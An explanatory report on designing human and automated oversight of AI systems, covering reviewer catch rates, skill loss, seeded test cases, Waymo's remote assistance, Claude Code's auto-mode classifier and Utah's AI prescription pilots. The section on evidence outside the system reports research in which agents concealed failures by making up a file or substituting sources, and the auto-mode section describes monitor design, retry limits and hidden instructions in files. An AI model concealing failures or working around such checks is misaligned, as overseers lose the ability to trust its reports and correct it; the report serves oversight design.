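Sánchez proposes that the difference depends on how easily a doctor can check the output. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials didn't test this explanation, but it fits the other evidence fairly well and suggests a practical step for deployers, which is to have the system give reasons that a reviewer can easily check. For example, a handler would find "Refuse: invalid receipt" hard to check, but could check "the date on this receipt is after the flight" in a few seconds.

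Some failures show up only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. When researchers later checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the system had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

### What reviewing does to the reviewer's skill

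The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some procedures. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

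This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the season may have differed. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill, for example because they had begun to wait for the software's prompts.

Another team examined the question in a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence so far inconsistent, because one observational study suggests a decline while a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss. Precautions against skill loss are reasonable, but nobody can yet say how large or common the loss is.

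Mitchell and colleagues go further, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer", which extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to the oversight of AI agents. They cite research on weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and over-reliance among people who use AI for long periods. Some of this evidence is early, including a study of brain connectivity during essay writing and developers' own accounts of losing focus. The evidence supports their concern more strongly than it supports a general claim that oversight degrades the people who do it.

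### Judging before seeing the answer

If a reviewer sees the system's recommendation, such as "refuse", before opening the file, it may anchor their judgment. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own view first. This also gives the deployer a record of what people would have decided unaided.

The main drawback of judging first is that it takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. If it added five minutes to the Dublin insurer's ten-minute review, each review would cost €7.50 instead of €5. To keep the threshold at 2%, handlers would then have to catch 75% of errors instead of 50%. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

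People can also become anchored to their own first judgment. One possible reason GPT-4 didn't help the physicians is that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial didn't test this. When a handler and the system disagree, the handler should therefore go back to the evidence or pass the file to a colleague who has seen neither answer.

A sensible compromise is to hide the system's answer from the reviewer in refusals and other high-stakes cases, and in a small random sample of the rest. In the others, a deployer could ask the reviewer one question before approval, such as what evidence would change their mind. Mitchell and colleagues call these questions reasoning probes and would save them for high-stakes moments. If one appears in every case, reviewers will probably learn to just type "none".

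### Evidence from outside the system

A reviewer who reads only the system's summary can miss errors, because a wrong summary can still make sense. The problem is worse with agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up a file or substituting another source for one they couldn't open, and recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

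The insurer's handler should be able to open the receipt, the airline's report and the customer's own message. The screen should also show the sent email, taken from the mail server, so that the handler can check any claim by the agent that it emailed the airline. Connecting these sources costs money, gives more people access to personal data and adds to the reviewer's reading time. A deployer can limit the burden by showing the two or three documents the decision depends on, as long as the reviewer can open the rest.

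### Explanations, feedback and training

An explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more, as Green warned. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation.

Evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 synthesis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers.

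In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest that the weak results may be partly because participants rarely learned the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis included conditions with this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval included zero. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result.

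It is still a plausible finding, since people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. But many deployers don't find out either. The insurer might learn about a wrong refusal months later from an appeal, or never. To give regular feedback, it would have to investigate a sample of claims thoroughly and show its handlers the results, including the cases where they wrongly overrode the system.

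The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that some decisions have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to prove that a biased decision occurred. They also argue that awareness doesn't address the design of the system and the workplace, which help cause the bias.

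A trial in Sánchez's review gives some support to that argument. All 44 physicians in it had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it. Deployers should train their reviewers but not treat the training as proof that they can resist bad advice.

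### Time, breaks and practice

A handler who needs ten minutes per file can review at most 48 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the insurer sends 100 a day, it has in effect decided that each review will take less than five minutes on average. The EDPS adds that the time needed depends on the question. Someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence.

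Longer reviews cost more and don't guarantee closer attention. If the software disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds, a tired reviewer can wait without reading the case. It is better to set the number of cases per shift and watch for signs of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, or that don't increase when cases become more complex. Neither sign is conclusive, since people also get faster as they learn.

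They also recommend compulsory breaks, and rotation between reviewing and other work. The lower catch rate after 50 prompts makes this advice plausible, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break would have restored attention. Breaks reduce the number of cases a team can handle, and rotation requires more people who know each job. A deployer can test whether breaks help by comparing catch rates before and after them.

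Rotation can include doing the original task without AI. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, compares this to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that employers should require such practice rather than rely on good intentions. This is a reasonable response to possible skill loss, although the evidence doesn't show how much practice people need.

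Practice on live cases can also harm someone. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, a patient whose doctor is practising without it is less likely to have an adenoma found. The insurer can avoid this by having handlers practise on closed claims with known outcomes, or by having the system check each decision before it takes effect. Practising for an afternoon a month would take up roughly 2.5% of each handler's working time.

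### Seeded test cases

A deployer can't calculate its catch rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know about the errors that everyone missed. It can estimate the rate by placing known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did in its trial. Mitchell and colleagues call these seeded test cases "canaries" and suggest that a missed one should trigger a break, a rotation or more training.

The insurer could run such a test as follows:

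1. Collect old claims that the system got wrong and a thorough investigation later corrected. Include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and wrong payments as well as wrong refusals.
2. Remove the names and put the claims into the handlers' normal queue, with the system's original wrong answer.
3. Add some old claims that the system got right, to measure how often handlers override correct answers.
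4. Block the test claims from reaching the payment system or a customer.
5. Record the results by type of error, time of day and number of cases already reviewed, and show handlers what they missed.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If handlers catch 25 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. At €5 a review, 200 seeded errors cost €1,000 in handlers' time, plus the work of preparing them. The insurer can afford that for the team as a whole, but collecting enough results to judge one person fairly would take a long time.

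The results also depend on how many test cases there are. If one real claim in 500 contains an error and the insurer seeds an error in one in every 20, handlers will learn to expect errors and may look harder. If they do, the review improves, but the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate without seeding. Seeded tests also cover only mistakes somebody already knows about, so they wouldn't have warned the insurer about the collapsed airline.

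Staff may reasonably object to the method. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a bonus depends on catching seeded errors, handlers may reject everything that looks slightly odd. The insurer should tell its staff that it uses test cases, but not which cases they are, and should first treat a poor result as a sign that the job needs changing.

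### Should people approve routine actions at all?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to treat the overseer's needs as equal in importance to the agent's capability. Developers would build the pauses, questions and better screens. Deployers would organise the breaks, practice and incentives, and make sure nobody reviews output they stand to benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues don't think any one of these measures is enough.

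They reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also worry that weak review could make later systems worse. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may get better at producing smooth summaries than correct work.

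They identify real problems, but their case for the remedies is much less developed. They drew their list of remedies from research on automation and psychology, and they say others still need to test many of the measures. Nobody has shown that the full set would raise a catch rate of 14% to anything near 89%.

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about routine requests. It would leave them to the classifier and have people review high-stakes changes. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had begun building a similar system. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, his prototype approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

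The two positions overlap more than they seem to, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgment, so that people can focus on decisions that do. The positions differ mainly over what happens to people who see only the difficult cases. Bainbridge's warning still applies here, because a reviewer who no longer handles ordinary cases may not recognise what is unusual about a hard one.

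The evidence favours the machine by a wide margin when clearly dangerous commands are mixed in with hundreds of harmless ones, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result. The trial doesn't apply to a claim that depends on a phone call, or to a tenant whose hardship isn't in any record. A deployer can reasonably stop asking people for routine approvals once an automated check has beaten the deployer's own reviewers on seeded cases, counting false alarms. It should then spend much of the time saved on practice and on longer reviews of the remaining cases. If the insurer cuts its handlers' hours instead, difficult claims will get the same hurried review as before, from people who see fewer ordinary claims each month.

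## Concentrating oversight in one team or spreading it

The Dublin insurer also has to decide who does its reviews. It could send every doubtful claim to a single team at head office, or let each claims handler approve what their own AI agent does. It could have two people check each claim separately, or have software check everything and pass only the exceptions to a person.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Speed | Who answers for a mistake | How it tends to break |
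|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | Trained specialists with few local facts | Fast until requests outnumber staff | The organisation, which can trace each answer | Everyone asks at once |
| Approval by each user | The person who set the task, often no specialist | No shared queue, but many interruptions | The user, at least on paper | Users tire or switch the checks off |
| Two independent reviewers | Two judgments of the same case | Slowest | Both reviewers, so possibly neither | Both make the same mistake |
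| Automated checker with exceptions | Consistent rules, but no facts beyond its input | Almost instant for most cases | Whoever set the rules, if anyone has named them | It repeats an error in every case, unnoticed |

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants work as a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends the pool a request, and an assistant with the right training answers it before returning to the pool.

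Senator Edward Markey questioned Waymo and six other companies about their remote assistants in February 2026 and published their replies together, beginning with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. According to Waymo's reply, assistants may check whether a car is clean or occupied, answer questions about the scene and suggest a path around an obstacle, but they may not steer, brake or accelerate. The car's software keeps driving while it waits for an answer, usually resolves the question before one arrives, and can reject a suggestion. Waymo's closest tool to remote driving lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training. Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

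A central team can specialise. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request before they handle live ones, and retrains them every six months. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. When all requests reach one place, a company can also learn from them. At Motional, another of the seven companies, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, after engineers improved how the cars avoid them.

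Pooling also shortens waits. Suppose a company's cars send enough requests to keep 25 assistants busy on average, and it has 30. If it splits them into five regional teams of six, each serving a fifth of the cars, a car waits about 18 seconds on average before someone picks up its request. If all 30 share one queue, the average wait falls to about 1.5 seconds, because any free assistant can help any car. (The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random and that answers vary in length but take 30 seconds on average.)

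### What the companies told Senator Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, summarises replies from seven autonomous vehicle companies. All seven refused to reveal how often people help their cars. Only Waymo uses assistants overseas, with about half of them in the Philippines, and it is the only company where a substantial share of assistants have no US driving licence. Average connection delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds each way, and there is no federal standard for them. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this.

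The secrecy about request rates is the most serious of these problems, because outsiders need them to tell how close a team is to its limit. Waymo replied that the figures would reveal trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not relevant to how well its cars perform, since the software resolves the vast majority by itself. Waymo could address the second objection by publishing only the number of requests that people answered.

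The concern about delay is weaker. Waymo's median delay is 250 milliseconds each way from abroad and 150 from US centres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. An assistant takes seconds to answer, and Waymo doesn't rely on assistants to avoid collisions, so an extra tenth of a second should rarely matter. In response to the concern about licences, Waymo says its Philippine staff hold local ones, are trained in the road rules where the cars drive, and don't handle the most complex emergencies.

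The replies also show how differently companies treat the people doing this work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assigns its staff 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo encourages tired assistants to log out, which is easy in a pool because the system sends their requests to someone else. But Waymo also measures how long they take to handle requests, as well as whether they are correct, and the time measure could discourage them from taking a second look.

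### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

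The car had stopped correctly, but a human assistant's advice led it to drive on. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so employing only people in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the mistake. Federal regulators are separately examining whether a software recall fixed the cars' behaviour near school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

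The incident also suggests a limit to the safeguard that all seven companies described. A car's software can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, and reject a path that would hit a cyclist. But this car requested help because its software had not determined whether the bus was loading, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could require matching answers from two assistants before a car drives on from a possible school bus. This would delay some cars by a few seconds, and the second assistant might make the same mistake.

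Central logging made the error traceable, because investigators could identify the question, the answer and the office it came from. Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, until they have retrained. That may be fair to passengers and pupils, but it doesn't address the company's decision to let one person's one-word answer be final. If Waymo corrected only the assistant, the assistant would be another moral crumple zone.

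### When every car asks at once

Waymo keeps its request rates secret, so the rates here are invented. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour that a person must answer, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 90,000 seconds of work every hour, enough to keep 25 of the 70 assistants on duty fully busy. At four requests per car an hour, the team would need 100 assistants, 30 more than it has on duty.

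At that higher rate, 70 assistants can answer 8,400 requests an hour, enough for 2,100 cars. If each car stands still while it waits for an answer, the queue will grow until about 900 of the 3,000 cars have stopped, for around six minutes at a time. Harder questions would have the same effect as more frequent ones, because if each answer took a minute, two requests an hour from each car would require 100 assistants.

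On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. The delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets.

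According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so the backlog may not explain every stalled car.

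The bottleneck came from Waymo's rule on confirmation requests, which it had introduced out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars. The requests had worked during smaller power cuts, but Waymo had not adjusted the rule as its fleet grew. Afterwards it changed the rule, giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the load without hiring anybody, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars can safely handle junctions where the traffic lights are out.

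Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

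Waymo paused its service as the power cut went on, but by then cars were already blocking streets. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Any deployer with a central team could set a workload limit in advance. In the invented example, Waymo might stop accepting new trips once requests to the team reach 6,720 an hour, which is 80% of what it can answer.

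More staff alone might not have cleared the streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so somebody would have had to move certain cars first. That is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time. A central team therefore needs at least one person who watches the whole system and doesn't answer individual requests.

### Letting each user approve

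Users who approve their own agents' actions don't have to wait for a central team, and they know what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The user could have seen at a glance whether it was the right job, while a central reviewer would have had to ask.

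But people who know their own work may not know how it affects everyone else's. A developer may not realise that a database the agent wants to change also serves the accounts department. Users also get tired, and Anthropic found that they accepted 93% of permission prompts.

Individual permissions also add up. If 300 employees each let their agents email customers, AI agents speak for the company even though no manager decided they should. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and records how they use it. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Anthropic that letting everyone build their own workflows without such records "would be very dangerous".

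Accountability looks simple under this arrangement. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," said Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who checks each action himself when an agent works on live systems. Holding the user responsible is reasonable for an engineer who understands the commands, but much less so for a claims handler who has to approve a database command to finish a letter. User approval works best when only the user knows what was intended, the effects stay within the user's own work, and there are few requests.

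### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer is useful only for errors that the first one misses. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of the system's errors. If their misses are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But two people who read the same summary on the same screen will often overlook the same thing. If p is the share that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then both miss:

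p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the correlation between the reviewers' misses is 0.5, 12% of errors get past both reviewers (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 200. The second catches 160 of those if the misses are independent, but only 80 if the correlation is 0.5. The insurer pays the same for the second review in both cases.

Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers suggests that people and software can miss the same problems too. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

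The deployer must also decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If either reviewer can stop the system's answer, the pair catches more errors but also overturns more correct answers. Assuming the reviewers make mistakes independently, two who each wrongly override 2% of correct answers would together stop almost 4%. If both have to object, they overturn very few correct answers but, under the same assumption, catch only 64% of errors, compared with 80% for one reviewer alone.

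Sharing a task can also make people less careful, which psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer working alone knows that any error they miss will reach the customer. If a colleague catches 80% of the errors the first reviewer misses, the first reviewer's extra care changes the outcome only one time in five. The colleague may also relax because somebody has already checked the file. Suppose this raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 35%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about 24% of errors, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer working alone.

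The insurer can measure this by seeding test cases and comparing what handlers catch alone with what they catch in pairs. It can also have each handler record a decision before seeing the other's, and send only some files to a second handler without telling the first which ones. Giving the two handlers different evidence would help most, for example by having one read the file while the other phones the airline.

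The EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One person's doubt is therefore enough to prevent action on a false match. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, if they consider it disproportionate.

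The Act requires separate verification, but it doesn't bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same suggested face are also likely to see the same resemblance. An agency would gain more from the rule if the second officer checked something else, such as whether the suspect was in another city that day.

### A checker that refers exceptions to people

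In Claude Code's auto mode, software takes over most of the user's approvals. As Anthropic describes it, each action that the agent proposes goes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do narrow types of action that the user has already allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
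3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including typed commands and requests to websites. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage looks again at whatever the first one flagged, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. If the agent is running without a user present, the software ends the session.

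The limits in the last step keep the agent from retrying until something gets through. They should seldom interrupt harmless work, since a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would have to check about 5,000 of them before making 20 such errors.

The classifier follows a fixed set of instructions with three parts that customers can edit: which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The default list has more than 20 prohibitions, including mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and sending internal data outside the company. A model has to interpret these rules and can get them wrong. Engineers at Nuro use the settings to ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so blocking them doesn't depend on a model's interpretation.

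Anthropic tried to make the classifier independent of the agent it checks. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions. The classifier isn't fully independent, because it ran on Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6 model when the company described this design and could share some of the agent's weaknesses.

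Withholding so much also leaves the classifier without useful context. If an agent tries to delete "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

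The user could have corrected that mistake but never got the chance, because an automated checker refers only the actions it blocks to the user. Someone should therefore also review a random sample of the actions it allows. That person needs the authority to change the rules, and the deployer should name who is responsible for the actions the checker allows. Otherwise the user can blame the checker, and the provider can blame the user for choosing the mode.

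Users can still add prohibitions and return to manual approval whenever they like. Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and Kai Zhou at Nuro checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. But when users switch auto mode on, the software drops their broad earlier permissions, such as permission to run any command, because these would let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier. Administrators can use Claude Code's managed settings to impose rules that individual users can't override.

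### Keeping the rules in one place and the facts in view

The insurer could combine all four arrangements. Software would check routine actions, and each handler would approve actions that depend on their own conversation with a customer. A central team would take cases of suspected fraud, and two people would separately check the few payments that are large and hard to recover.

Even with review spread out like this, each rule needs a single owner, or three offices may end up with three standards of proof for lost luggage. The head of claims, who already owns the escalation threshold, should own the standard of proof too. Scope decisions belong higher up, with a director.

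Handlers should be free to tighten the limits on the agent in their own cases, but they should need the director's permission to loosen them. Checking every letter before the agent sends it may slow down a handler's own cases, but letting the agent send letters unread puts customers at risk.

A central owner can easily miss local facts. Suppose head office tells the system to treat handwritten baggage reports as suspicious. Handlers who deal with a small island airport know that it writes every report by hand, but head office sees only that refusals there have risen and may take this as proof of fraud. In San Francisco, people on the street had trouble even reaching those who could help. City officials told a March 2026 hearing that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case, according to SFCTA.

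The rule's owner should therefore personally review some cases from every office each month. Handlers need a way to report that a rule doesn't fit, and the owner should have to answer within a few days. Until the owner answers, a local manager should be able to send the affected claims to a person instead of letting the system refuse them. This adds some reviews but doesn't change the rule for anyone else.

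An owner also has no authority over agents run by other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of deployment: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and open settings with no central authority. If the insurer's agent negotiates with an airline's agent, the head of claims can change the instructions of the insurer's agent only. The two companies would have to agree beforehand on who can halt the exchange and how to reach that person.

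San Francisco had a similar problem, though without negotiating agents, because the city couldn't direct Waymo's cars and the company couldn't direct traffic. City officials expect Waymo to obey emergency geofences, digital boundaries that keep driverless cars out of an area. A fire chief who can use one to close a street to robotaxis makes one narrow scope decision, based on facts that a remote assistant in Michigan or the Philippines doesn't have.

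## Deciding to widen a system's autonomy

A deployer can easily give a system more autonomy without much thought, because usually nothing goes wrong that day. Suppose the housing council's system already pays benefit in full when all of an applicant's records match, and the council wants to extend this to self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. After one signature from the director of housing, the system decides thousands of applications that nobody checks beforehand.

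### A procedure in five steps

1. **Define the new scope.** "Self-employed applicants" is too loose. "Applicants with one business and two years of tax returns, full awards only" is narrow enough for software to enforce. The definition should also list what stays with a caseworker.
2. **State the evidence required, before collecting any.** The deployer writes down how many cases it needs, what counts as a serious error, how many errors it will accept and who does the reviewing.
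3. **Run the system with full review.** It recommends an answer, and a person decides every case before anything takes effect.
4. **Move to review after the fact.** The system acts by itself, and a person checks every case within a fixed time.
5. **Move to sampling.** People check a random share of the cases, along with every complaint.

A named person should decide on each increase in a system's autonomy in writing, and state in the same document what would return the system to full review. That person's budget or bonus shouldn't depend on the decision.

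The move from step 3 to step 4 matters most. During full review, a mistake that the reviewer catches harms nobody. After the move, the money or medicine has gone out before anyone checks, so the deadline for checking has to be short enough that reviewers can still undo most of the damage. A caseworker who finds an overpayment the next morning can probably stop it, but one who finds it six weeks later has to ask the tenant for the money back.

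### Utah's two prescription pilots

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* announced the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

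The company, Doctronic, first checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and a national record of dispensed drugs. Its AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The AI can renew about 190 common medicines, but it is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

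The second pilot goes further and, since October 2026, has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. It must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

Both pilots loosen review in the same order:

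| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients in the original agreement | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of cases each month |

Each medication group in the Doctronic pilot now advances separately once it has had 250 prescriptions, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* also gave the figure as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract that the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025, published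 as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), instead sets the figure at 250 patients, whatever drug they take.

The new rule is better. Under the old one, if only five of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, the pilot could have moved on with almost no evidence about them.

Besides reaching the number, a company needs approval from the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for each move to the second phase. Under the office's general policy on clinical pilots, a company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. The company may propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing regulator must accept them.

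### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026 the state released data from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI sent the other 28% to a physician, who agreed in 69% of those cases that this was right and otherwise called it overly cautious. The real sample was small, but for every 1,000 requests the percentages work out as follows:

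| AI's answer | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| Send to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 found this overly cautious |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They had the training to disagree and often did, but their employer benefits if the pilot advances. The state has since begun an independent review.

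They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, a physician reading the interview might see nothing wrong. An agreement rate can't reveal that error, but interviewing a random sample of patients again could.

The company's physicians also produced a higher agreement rate, 97%, which counts every case where at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had wanted more information instead of approving the renewal. Nobody reviewed the 655 approvals a second time, so this procedure could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of those approvals to a second physician.

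State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable point in the AI's favour. Doctronic also graded its disagreements by medical risk, and in the early months none rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. So 91% agreement doesn't mean that 9% of renewals were dangerous. However, when two physicians disagree, at least one is wrong, and a renewal that both approve can still be a mistake.

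Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. The first term ran to October 2026, and the office says any continuation needs a new decision.

### Choosing the pass mark in advance

Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no threshold for a good enough result.

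Utah's later pilots must meet numerical thresholds. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. For pilots like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that force the AI to refuse or escalate. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

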